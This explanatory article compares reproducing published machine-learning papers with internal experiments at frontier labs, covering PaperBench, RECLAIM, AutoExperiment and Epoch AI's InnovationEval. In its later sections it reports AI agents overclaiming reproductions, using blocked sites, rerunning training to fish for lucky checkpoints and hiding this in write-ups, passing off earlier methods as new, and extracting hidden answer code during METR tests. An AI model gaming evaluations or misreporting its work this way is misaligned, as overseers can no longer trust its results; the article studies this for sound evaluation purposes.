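# How reproducing a published machine-learning paper differs from running an experiment inside a frontier AI lab

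## What are the two kinds of work, and why are they compared?

Reproducing a machine-learning paper means rebuilding or rerunning its experiments to get the published results again. Researchers do this to check a finding or learn a method, and in recent years it has also become a test for AI agents, which are language models that work on a task by themselves, writing and running code over many steps. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train models at or near the most capable level of their day. They run internal experiments on their own models, with their own code and hardware, to decide how to build the next one. When an agent does well at reproducing papers, people often take its score as a sign that it could do a frontier lab's research too. How well the score predicts this depends on how much the two kinds of work have in common.

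### How a lab makes a language model

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts out a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, software feeds the model an enormous quantity of general text and keeps nudging the parameters, so that the tokens which really did come next would have had a higher probability. The number that this process drives down is the loss. For a text of N tokens it is

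$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69, and the loss would fall to zero if that probability rose to one.

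Anthropic, one of the richest labs in the field, reduced its models' loss by only about a quarter in three and a half years. Its first Claude model, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313, and Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model in late 2026, had a loss of 0.237, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Figures from different labs cannot be compared, because the loss depends on the test text and the unit of averaging.

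Post-training follows pretraining and shapes the model's abilities and behaviour. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of post-training. 机器之心 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, yet their scores on Anthropic's index of combined benchmark results rose from 130 to 140.5. So labs also need evaluation, which means testing finished or half-finished models on tasks that people care about.

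Before training a model, researchers choose its internal design, the mix of text it will train on, and its hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust. One hyperparameter is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. To test whether a change helps, researchers train a model with it and compare that model with a baseline, the existing version. An ablation is an experiment that adds or removes a single component to measure its effect.

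Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, an account of how the company built a small open model, contains a typical ablation. The engineers wanted to replace the usual form of attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, with a variant that uses less memory during text generation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the variant on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The variant performed as well as the original, so they adopted it. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses, at six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 3 billion × 100 billion, or about 1.8 × 10²¹, for this run.

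### Reproducing a paper

To reproduce a paper, a person or agent first has to read it and establish what its authors claim, which experiments support each claim, and what data and hyperparameters they used. Papers leave out some details, so *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a test that asks agents to reproduce 20 conference papers, includes an addendum of clarifications from the original authors for each paper.

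The agent then needs working code, and the tests differ a good deal in how much they provide. CORE-Bench, an earlier test, gives the agent the authors' code and data, and the agent has to get them running again. PaperBench bars the authors' code, so the agent writes everything from the paper's description. Then it runs the experiments, fixes what breaks, and compares its numbers with the reported ones.

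PaperBench includes a paper on what language models forget when they are trained further. One grading criterion requires an agent's results to show that removing a particular term from the paper's forecasting method lowers the average score in every setup tested. A lab might run a similar ablation for its own purposes, but anyone who has read the paper already knows the result of this one.

None of this makes the task trivial. Starace and colleagues put a complete reproduction at several days of expert work at the least.

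### Running an experiment inside a lab

Outsiders have only a rough picture of the work inside frontier labs. Anthropic acknowledged in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) that the world cannot see what goes on there. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop that included researchers from frontier companies, divides the work by job. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas get compute. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, find bugs, and build datasets and training environments.

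For the order of the steps, the best guide among open accounts of this kind is Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), though it comes from a company that trains much smaller models than the frontier labs do. Put together with the division of labour above, it suggests roughly this path for a change to pretraining:

1. Someone chooses an idea. A team usually has more ideas than compute, so this is already a bet.
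2. An engineer implements it in the lab's code, on top of everything the current training recipe contains.
3. The team tests it small, against a baseline. Hugging Face puts the small ablation at the start of every big model, and treats each later change to the baseline as a risk to remove before going on.
4. Researchers extrapolate, typically with a scaling law, a formula fitted to small runs that relates loss to model size, data or compute.
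5. The idea has to win a place in a large run. Such a run has one recipe, and two changes that each help alone may not help together.
6. Engineers watch the run for crashes and for sudden jumps in the loss, and decide whether to step in.
7. The lab decides what to keep. This is harder than it sounds, because the large run rarely has a twin without the change, and so nobody measures directly how much the change contributed.

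Most readers of published research see little of this. Hugging Face complains that reports show only what worked and leave out the late-night debugging, the loss spikes, and a subtle bug in the code that splits a model across several chips.

Many internal experiments don't involve pretraining. A lab may want to know whether a new reinforcement-learning environment (a set of practice tasks with an automatic grader) makes the model better or only teaches it to get high scores from the grader. Anthropic runs thousands of these environments, according to 机器之心, and Kaplan warns that a carelessly designed reward in even one of them can lead to misaligned behaviour under heavy training.

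Toner and colleagues cite a small qualitative study that split AI research into six activities: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. A published paper supplies the hypothesis and most of the design, so reproducing it largely involves running experiments and analysing results, which also take up much of an engineer's day in a lab. A good reproduction score is evidence that an agent can do that part of the job, but far weaker evidence that it would have thought of the experiment or judged it worth the compute.

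| | Reproducing a published paper | Internal experiment at a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the answer | The authors, and everyone who has read the paper | Nobody when the work starts |
| Whose code | The authors' released code, or new code written from the paper | The lab's private code, which colleagues on the same model also use |
| Compute | In PaperBench's main experiments, one chip for up to 12 hours | Anything from a small test to a training run on the order of 10²⁶ operations |
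| Test of success | Agreement with the reported results | A gain over the baseline that survives in a much larger run |
| People | One agent, or one researcher working alone | Scientists and engineers, with others who manage the hardware |
| What an error costs | A failed attempt, at roughly $400 in model fees for 12 hours | Wasted time on a large cluster, or a flaw in the next model |

### The difference in scale

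Compute is the easiest of these differences to put a number on. In the main PaperBench experiments each agent had a single A10, a data-centre chip whose peak speed NVIDIA, its maker, lists as 125 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Twelve hours is 43,200 seconds, so the most that an agent could have got out of the chip is

125 × 10¹² × 43,200 ≈ 5.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

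A training run of 10²⁶ operations is nearly 20 million times larger. The same A10, running nonstop at full speed, would need about 25,000 years to finish it.

This comparison needs some caveats. Real programs do not keep a chip running at its peak speed, and when Starace and colleagues ran the agents' finished scripts from a clean start, the scripts took 5.5 minutes on average. But the agents also had $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's services, and any computation they bought there ran on other machines. PaperBench's own rules do not restrict compute, and the 12-hour limit was a practical choice for these experiments.

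The figure of 10²⁶ is an upper reference, not the size of a typical frontier run. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less compute than this, in many cases considerably less. 机器之心 credits the statement to Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, who added that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification that the count includes post-training. The statement covers only most of the models, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on that post that it is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶.

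According to 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in what models can do. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs also use it for exploratory experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If he is right, much of the progress comes from the experiments that precede a big run, and the factor of 20 million is misleading because it compares a reproduction attempt with the big run instead of with those experiments.

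An ordinary internal experiment is much smaller than a flagship training run, but probably still needs far more compute than one A10 can supply. Hugging Face's attention ablation took about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, which is more than 300 times what an A10 could deliver in 12 hours and about 1/55,000 of a 10²⁶-operation run. Frontier labs seldom publish the sizes of their own small experiments, so the ratios for a typical one are unknown. Their budgets suggest that they can afford a great many. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's company-wide spending on compute and infrastructure, not just for research, at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

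### Why people compare them

Reproducing published papers has become a public stand-in for research inside frontier labs, because anyone can give an agent a published paper and grade the result, but nobody outside a lab can do the same with the lab's next idea. Starace and colleagues offered their reproduction benchmark, PaperBench, as a measure for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the policies that tie precautions to what a model can do. A bilingual text on the Chinese site 53AI calls reproducing existing research a prerequisite for original research, but adds that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI speeds up AI development. Most evidence of that speedup stays inside the labs. When the nonprofit evaluator METR studied the question with a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),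 Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Governments and labs want such tests to give early notice of AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the work of developing AI. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which that work speeds up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate in the outside world. Britain's AI Security Institute paid for interviews with AI researchers on how to evaluate the relevant abilities, which it presented in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of such automation, as Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*

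## What do paper-reproduction tests measure, and how do AI agents score?

An agent that scores 30% on PaperBench may not have reproduced a single result. The score is the weighted share of small requirements the agent meets, averaged over 20 papers, and many requirements concern the code it writes, regardless of the results that code produces. Newer tests count whole claims, or experiments that an agent got working after someone deleted part of the code, so how capable an agent looks can depend on the test.

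### How PaperBench grading works

The 20 papers were all talks or spotlights at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They cover 12 topics, including reinforcement learning, robustness and probabilistic methods. For each paper, Starace and colleagues spent several weeks with one of its authors writing a rubric, which is a tree of requirements. The top requirement is to reproduce the paper's core contributions. It is split into the separate contributions, which are split further until an expert who knows the paper could check each item in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these final items, called leaves.

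The agent never sees the rubric. It gets the paper and an addendum of clarifications, and it may browse the web except for blocked sites, which include the authors' code. It must submit a folder of code with one script that runs everything. The graders copy the folder to a fresh machine and run the script, which helps them tell real output from numbers the agent typed in beforehand.

Each leaf is a check of one of three things: whether the source code appears to implement something correctly (code development), whether a particular experiment ran when the script did (execution), or whether the output agrees with a finding in the paper (result match). Across the 20 papers, there are 3,674 code-development leaves, 4,076 execution leaves and only 566 result-match leaves, about 7% of the total. Most of the checks are therefore on code and execution, but because the leaves carry different weights,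 7% is not the share of the score that depends on results.

A leaf scores 1 or 0. Every item above it gets the weighted average of the items directly below:

$$s_{\text{parent}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose a paper proposes a new way to train an image classifier and reports that it beats the usual method by two points. It also reports an ablation in which removing one component eliminates most of the gain. An agent writes all the code correctly, but the main training run crashes on the fresh machine. The ablation runs but gives the wrong result.

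| Branch (weight) | Leaf | Type | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison (3) | Both training methods are in the code | Code | 2 | 1 |
| | Both models trained and their accuracies are on file | Execution | 1 | 0 |
| | The new method wins by about two points | Result | 2 | 0 |
| Ablation (1) | The code can switch the component off | Code | 1 | 1 |
| | The ablation ran | Execution | 1 | 1 |
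| | Most of the gain disappears | Result | 2 | 0 |

The main comparison scores (2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0) / 5 = 0.40, and the ablation scores (1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.50. The whole paper scores (3 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.50) / 4 = 0.425, so the agent gets 42.5% without reproducing either finding. If nothing had run, the code alone would have scored 36.25%.

Starace and colleagues note that a rubric could consist only of result leaves, since matching the results is what reproduction means, but they deliberately included other leaves so that scores would rise gradually as agents improve. That suits a test for tracking progress, but the total score alone doesn't distinguish an agent that fully reproduced a few findings from one that wrote a lot of decent code and got no results. A cheaper variant, which grades only the code leaves, gives some idea of the gap between writing code and reproducing results. OpenAI's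 o1 model scored 43.4% on the variant and 24.4% on the full test with the same setup. The correlation between its scores on the two was only 0.48.

Grading one attempt by hand takes an expert tens of hours, so a language model grades each leaf separately, for about $66 an attempt. To check this judge, Starace and colleagues had people grade attempts at five papers and compared the results. The judge's F1 score was 0.83, against 0.49 for random guessing. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of leaves passed by the judge that people also passed, and recall R is the share of leaves passed by people that the judge also passed. With hundreds of leaves per paper, random errors mostly cancel out. Consistent leniency toward plausible-looking code would be a bigger problem, because averaging wouldn't remove it.

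### PaperBench scores since 2025

When PaperBench came out in April 2025, the best agent in the main experiments ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored below 10%. Most of the models stopped early, reporting either that they had finished or that they had hit a problem they could not solve. Starace and colleagues then removed the option to stop early and told the models to work in small steps. o1's score rose to 24.4%, while Claude's fell to 16.1%. The models had not changed, so a PaperBench score also depends heavily on the harness, the software and instructions that turn a model into an agent.

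PaperBench compared o1 with eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. On three of the papers, the humans scored 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for o1. The humans had some advantages, since each took a paper they felt confident about, they could use AI assistants, and their score comes from the best of three attempts per paper. These advantages don't as easily explain the difference in how the scores changed over time. o1 led in the early hours but gained almost nothing after the first, while the humans started slowly, kept improving and overtook it after about a day.

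The newest scores on the full set of 20 papers are higher, but by less than one might expect after a year of fast progress. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, gave each agent 24 hours and one NVIDIA H20 chip per paper. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 29.45% with the GPT-5.5 model. Their system, AiScientist, scored 33.73% with GLM-5, a Chinese model, at about a third of the cost per paper.

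AiScientist splits the job among agents that read the paper, set priorities, write code and run experiments. They keep their plans, logs and diagnoses in shared files, so agents called in later can see what has already failed. This organisation of the work raised GLM-5's score by 11 points, from about 22.5% with a simpler harness. Removing the shared files lowered the score by 6.4 points, mostly in the later rounds of refinement. This fits the 2025 human comparison, in which o1 wrote a lot of code in an hour but could not build on it.

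Scores also varied widely between papers. Codex scored 57% on a paper about adapting image models with masks and 1.5% on one about forgetting in reinforcement learning.

None of these figures is directly comparable to the original 21.0%, because Chen and colleagues used a different judge (GPT-5.4), a different chip and twice the time. The 33.73% score also doesn't show that agents are still behind the PhDs, because the PhDs' 41.4% covers only three papers. Stronger models have come out since, so the best agents of December 2026 would probably score higher.

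OpenAI used a smaller version of the test for the GPT-5.2 system card, the testing document that accompanied the model in December 2025. This version included only the ten papers that each need less than 10 gigabytes of outside data, and the models had no web access. GPT-5.2 scored one percentage point below an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The coding version, GPT-5.2-Codex, then set the company's record on the test, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). OpenAI still concluded that neither new model had reached its "High" level for AI self-improvement, which it equates with a good mid-career research engineer. It based that judgment on several tests, including some built from its own engineers' code changes and past bugs.

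### Whole claims instead of partial credit

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to reproduce much less of each paper than PaperBench does, but it judges success more strictly. It takes 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another large machine-learning conference, and sets one result from each as the target. The result comes from the experiment that needs the least compute while still supporting the paper's central claim. For a paper on tuning image-and-text models without the usual training computations, for example, the target is 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite pictures. The agent must run the experiment itself and get within a preset tolerance of the target.

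Unlike PaperBench, RECLAIM lets agents use whatever the authors released, and it groups papers into three tiers on that basis. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, was the strongest of the four agents overall.

| Tier | What the authors released | What the agent has to do | Reproduced by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best of the four agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and trained weights | Get the released model working and measure it | 14 of 34 (41%) | 41% |
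| Retrain | Code and data | Train the model, then measure it | 9 of 33 (27%) | 27% |
| Reimplement | No code, though the data are public | Write the method from the paper | 4 of 33 (12%) | 15% |

Muse Spark 1.2, which runs through Meta's service, did best on papers without code. It succeeded on five of 33 (15%), one more than DeepSeek, and the usual 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 7% to 31%. Each agent tried each paper only once, so the ranking at this tier means little. However, all four agents did worst on it, with 13 successes in 132 attempts between them. The difference between the other two tiers is less clear. Three of the four agents had a higher average grade when they had to train the model than when they were given a trained one.

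The rate for the whole conference would be a little higher than the bottom row suggests, because most authors release code. Of the 687 papers that Salunkhe and colleagues classified, 33% would belong in the Run tier, 44% in Retrain and 13% in Reimplement. Weighting DeepSeek's three rates by those shares gives about 30%.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, grades each attempt from its logs and output files, under instructions to treat the agent's report as unproven. It traces every number back to the run that produced it and checks that the experiment was the right one. It can recompute a metric from the saved outputs but does not repeat the experiment. Grades go from 0 to 10, and copying a number from the paper results in a 0. A grade of 8 or more counts as reproduced, and 6 or more as at least a partial result. Three people also graded all 396 attempts that got started, without seeing the model's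 grades. The model agreed with them on whether a paper was reproduced with an F1 of 0.82.

This level of suspicion seems justified, since the agents claimed 128 reproductions and the auditor confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7, the weakest agent, claimed 43 but achieved 10, while DeepSeek claimed 19 when the auditor found 27. Ranking the two by their own reports would have wrongly placed MiniMax-M2.7 above DeepSeek.

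Partial success was much more common than full success. At the Retrain tier, MiniMax got a verified partial result or better on 27% of papers, DeepSeek on 67% and Muse Spark on 70%, while full reproduction ranged only from 15% to 27%. The better agents usually built something that partly worked but did not reach the reported number. In 76 of the 400 agent-paper pairs, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment and landed outside the tolerance. Some of these misses may not be the agent's fault, because results vary with the random seed and the hardware, and the paper itself may be wrong. Salunkhe and colleagues did not have people reproduce the same papers on the same machines, so they cannot separate these causes. Counting all 76 as successes would raise the overall rate of full reproduction from 18% to 37%, which is a generous upper limit.

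Most other failures involve poor judgment about what to run or check. In the most common type, with 63 cases, the agent wrote the method from scratch and never compared any part of it with a number in the paper. In another 46 cases the agent ran the wrong experiment, and in 38 it measured the wrong released file. Agents that succeeded usually ran the authors' main script. When they had to rebuild something, they tested the rebuilt part against a number reported in the paper before spending compute on it.

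Lack of compute explains little of why the agents fail. Salunkhe and colleagues gave each paper its own budget of up to 96 H100-hours (an H100-hour is one hour on one NVIDIA H100 chip), and failed attempts used 29% of their budget on average. On the 12 papers with the largest budget, the four agents together used 6.2% of the available compute and succeeded in one of 48 attempts. The most likely explanation is that experiments that need more compute also tend to be more complicated, but 12 papers are too few to be sure.

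RECLAIM did not test any Claude, GPT or Gemini models because of the cost. The 15% is therefore the score for four cheaper models, not an upper limit for AI agents in 2026.

### Hiding the code a little at a time

RECLAIM's tiers may differ in more than the missing code, since authors who publish only the paper may also write different kinds of papers. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with AutoExperiment, a test that varies how much code is missing from the same papers. It uses four papers with public code and deletes one to five functions at a time, chosen from 85 that the experiments depend on. The agent gets the remaining code, the command that runs the experiment, and the paper with its numerical results removed. It passes if all its results fall within 5% of what the original code produces.

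| Model | One function hidden | Two functions hidden | One-function rate squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

With five functions missing, most models hardly ever passed. Kim and colleagues present the steep fall as evidence that moving from running code to writing it is hard. The last column suggests a simpler explanation, that most of the drop comes from having to restore several functions in the same task. If an agent restores one function with probability p, and its chances on different functions are independent, it will restore two with probability p². The measured rates are somewhat lower than that, but with 94 two-function tasks the differences could be mostly chance, except perhaps for GPT-4o mini.

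That matters for reading the curve today because all four models date from 2024 and early 2025. A model that succeeds on 36.5% of functions would get five in a row right 0.6% of the time, compared with 77% of the time for a model that succeeds on 95%. A moderate gain in reliability on small pieces can therefore look like a sudden jump on whole papers, and a near-zero score on whole papers is weak evidence of how far away that jump is.

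Kim and colleagues also tested GPT-4o without the paper. With one function hidden, it passed 34.1% of the time, almost the same as the 35.3% with the paper, because the surrounding code often showed what the missing function had to do. With four functions hidden and no paper, it failed completely. So reproducing a paper from nearly complete code mostly tests the ability to read code, and understanding the paper starts to matter only when much of the code is missing.

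### Which papers end up in the tests

Published papers are already a selected sample, since conferences mostly accept work in which the new method did what its inventors hoped. Test designers narrow the sample further. Kim and colleagues wanted papers that other researchers had already reproduced, with well-kept code that closely follows the text. CORE-Bench, the earlier test in which agents rerun the authors' code, leaves out papers that do not reproduce, and Salunkhe and colleagues report that recent models have nearly solved it. Papers that haven't been screened this way are harder to reproduce. Salunkhe and colleagues also cite a long-running effort by Edward Raff, who tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 162, or 64%.

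Designers choose papers known to reproduce so that they can attribute any failure to the agent. RECLAIM has no such filter, which makes it closer to what a researcher would meet in practice, but in 76 attempts nobody can tell whether the agent or the paper was at fault.

PaperBench has the most explicit filters. Starace and colleagues removed papers that need training across several machines, depend on closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, require new data from human participants, or lack enough detail to work from. They also dropped papers if at least three quarters of the authors had affiliations that made cooperation unlikely, for instance because they worked at commercial labs. They then wrote to 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help. These steps make sense for a test that must run on one machine and have a fair answer key, but together they exclude much of the published work that most resembles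 what frontier labs do.

Cost further limits which results are tested. Papers usually emphasize their largest model, but RECLAIM targets the smallest experiments that support the claim, and Salunkhe and colleagues picked the cheapest papers first within each budget band. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) goes further, giving agents 60 minutes and one seventh of an H200 chip to redraw a single figure from a paper. When the full experiment doesn't fit within those limits, the agents have to design a faithful smaller one. The other tests don't require this design decision, but the target figure still already exists.

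The text of a paper also saves an agent a lot of work. Papers are written for readers outside the project, so they state the question, define the method, name the baselines and list at least some of the hyperparameters. Where the text falls short, PaperBench provides the addendum. RECLAIM even tells the agent which number to aim for, though not the settings that produced it.

The agent's training data may also have included the answer. Almost all the PaperBench papers have public code. In 2025, Starace and colleagues thought the models of the day were probably too old to have trained on it, but warned that this would change. The papers are from 2024, so the training data of models built on recent web text may now include both the papers and the code. In RECLAIM, every agent is newer than the papers. The risk is lower at its Reimplement tier, where there is no released code to memorise, and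 that may account for part of the gap between tiers.

Answers can also leak during the test. Starace and colleagues found that agents had used blocked sites in 10 of 646 runs, and scored those runs zero. In nine of the RECLAIM attempts, the main failure was that the agent reported a number from the authors' files instead of measuring it.

Developers can also train agents on the task itself, without leaking any particular answer. Falck and colleagues turned 100 papers into 310 figure-redrawing tasks and used 242 of them for reinforcement learning on a fairly small model of 27 billion parameters, which directs Codex to write the code. The trained agent, Faraday, beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex working alone on 73% of machine-learning tasks. It also beat both on 60% of tasks in AI applied to the sciences, a field it had not trained on, so it learned something more general than the answers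 to particular papers. Those tasks still came with a finished paper and a known figure to recover, and Faraday's average lead over Codex on them was about 8%.

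## What is harder about an experiment whose answer nobody knows?

Someone reproducing a paper already knows that its idea worked at least once. The paper also gives the rough size of the effect, the measurements that revealed it, and a target number that shows when the work is done. A researcher running an internal experiment has none of this information. The idea may be worthless, or it may produce a gain that is too small to detect or that the usual measurements miss. When a run shows no improvement, the researcher has to decide whether to look for a mistake in the code or give up on the idea.

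### A bad idea or a bug

Mistakes in training code often don't crash the run. The loss still goes down, but the final score is a little worse than it should have been. Someone reproducing a paper can catch such a mistake by comparing their results with the published numbers, as the successful agents in RECLAIM did.

Someone reproducing a published paper should treat a failed run differently from someone testing a new idea, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 30% of first attempts at coding an idea contain a bug that wipes out the gain, and ignore random variation. Of 100 published ideas, say 90 work. Bugs make 27 of those fail, and the 10 bad ideas fail anyway, so 73% of the failures are working ideas with a bug, and it makes sense to keep debugging. Now suppose that only 10 of 100 untested ideas work. Bugs make three of those fail, and the 90 bad ideas fail too, so only 3% of the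 failures are working ideas with a bug. Debugging all 93 would mostly waste time, but dropping them all would lose three of the ten good ideas.

A bug that only halves the gain is even harder to notice. If a paper reports a gain of two points and the new code gives one, the person reproducing it can tell that something is wrong. An internal researcher who sees one point will probably take it as the true size of the effect, and may reject the idea because the gain seems too small to justify using it.

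Some checks work without a known answer. For example, a researcher can switch off the change and confirm that the code still reproduces the baseline's score. This catches accidental damage to the baseline but not a mistake inside the new method.

### How many apparent wins are false

Random variation can also make a useless change appear to help. Two runs with the same settings but different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training) end with slightly different scores.

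Suppose a lab tests 100 ideas, of which 10 truly help. Its test catches 80% of the helpful ideas and wrongly passes 5% of the rest. That gives 10 × 0.80 = 8 real wins and 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 false ones, so 36% of the apparent wins are false. An error rate of 5% sounds low, but it applies to the useless ideas, and there are nine times as many of those. In general,

$$\text{false share of wins} = \frac{\alpha(1-\pi)}{\alpha(1-\pi) + \rho\,\pi}$$

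where π is the share of ideas that help, α is the rate at which the test passes useless ideas, and ρ is the rate at which it catches helpful ones. With the same test, the result depends heavily on π:

| Ideas that truly help, out of 100 | Real wins | False wins | False share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (much like published ideas) | 72 | 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 8 | 4.5 | 36% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 75% |

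Nobody outside the labs knows which row is closest to the labs' work. But the first row shows why someone reproducing a paper can usually believe a positive result, while a researcher inside a lab should be more careful with the same result.

The standard remedy is to test the winners again. If the second test is independent and equally good, 6.4 real wins and about 0.2 false ones remain, and the false share drops to roughly 3%. By then the lab has lost 3.6 of its 10 good ideas and run another dozen or so experiments.

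A researcher running a new experiment has to decide how many runs each test needs without knowing the size of the gain. Under the usual statistical assumptions, a test that detects a gain of δ 80% of the time and passes 5% of useless changes needs about 12.4 × (σ/δ)² runs of the new method and as many of the baseline, where σ is the standard deviation between identical runs. If σ is one point and a paper reports a gain of two points, about three runs of each are enough. A gain of half a point requires about 50 of each. When no paper has reported the gain, the researcher has to guess it, and if the guess is too high, the test will have too few runs to detect the real gain reliably.

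### Picking the best of several runs

Reruns make a result more reliable if the researcher averages them. If the researcher keeps only the best, they make it less reliable. When a change does nothing and its scores follow a normal distribution, the best of n runs will on average look better than the change really is by

$$E_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx$$

standard deviations, where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. For two runs this comes to 0.56, for ten runs 1.54, and for a hundred 2.51. So if identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the best of ten runs of a useless change will look about 0.6 points better than it is.

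This makes the test in the earlier example unreliable. A useless idea has a 5% chance of passing in one run, but a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% chance of passing at least once in ten. The lab would then see about 36 false wins and 10 real ones, so 78% of its apparent wins would be false. A fair comparison gives the baseline the same number of tries. That comparison can be hard to win. 机器之心's *复杂的Harness Evolution，甚至不如多跑几遍* (2026) reports on research in which elaborate automatic changes to an agent's harness did no better than running the agent a few more times.

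### InnovationEval

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested agents on a problem with a known answer that the agents had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes early results from this test, called InnovationEval. The hidden answer was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique from a recent paper in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

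Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. The agents had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next, all without internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs (the chips that train models) for about 16 days. This budget was about 30 times the largest in RECLAIM.

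Neither came close. Fable 5's technique did not improve the main scores. Sol's method achieved, on a generous reading, 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. If the baseline had scored 50 and SDPO 60, Sol's method would have scored 53.5. But it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times, and counted only the part of the method that was within the scope of the task, the figure fell to 15%, or 51.5 in the same example. Adjusting for training time is the right way to judge usefulness to a lab, because the lab could have used the extra time to train the baseline for longer. Even the 15% seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to.

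Both agents overstated what they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which made a high score by luck more likely. Their working notes show that both recognised that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly and for only some of the measurements, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods at length as if they were new, with little mention of the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

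In June, METR (2026) found so much cheating in its own tests of Sol that it could not reliably measure the model's ability. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

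Overclaiming does more damage when nobody knows the answer. RECLAIM's grader could check inflated claims against a published number and a known experiment. With a new method, someone has to go through the logs to find out how many runs there were and which ones the agent left out. Owen and Bye think this need for careful checking undercuts the value of using AI for research.

### When the agents knew the method

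New models came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they showed signs of having memorised its details. This should have made the task more like a reproduction, but the models still did not match the paper's result.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by building its method on a partial version of SDPO. Its account of the work never mentioned SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for that term. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but dropped it after several negative results. The change it then presented as its main innovation contributed little to its score. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but Fable 5 still scored below the original.

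Fable 5.1's decision to drop SDPO looks like the mistake in the bug example. SDPO was known to work, so several failures in a row were much better evidence of a fault in the code or settings than of a bad idea. Dropping an untested method would have been reasonable, but the model apparently remembered this one from a paper, so dropping it was probably wrong.

These later trials also complicate the main result. Even agents with the paper did not easily match SDPO, so some of the gap must come from difficulty carrying out the idea, not just from failing to find it. Owen and Bye read it the same way. Nobody can calculate from these trials how much each difficulty contributed, because most of them used different models. Only Fable 5 tried the task both with and without the paper, and it is a single model on a single problem.

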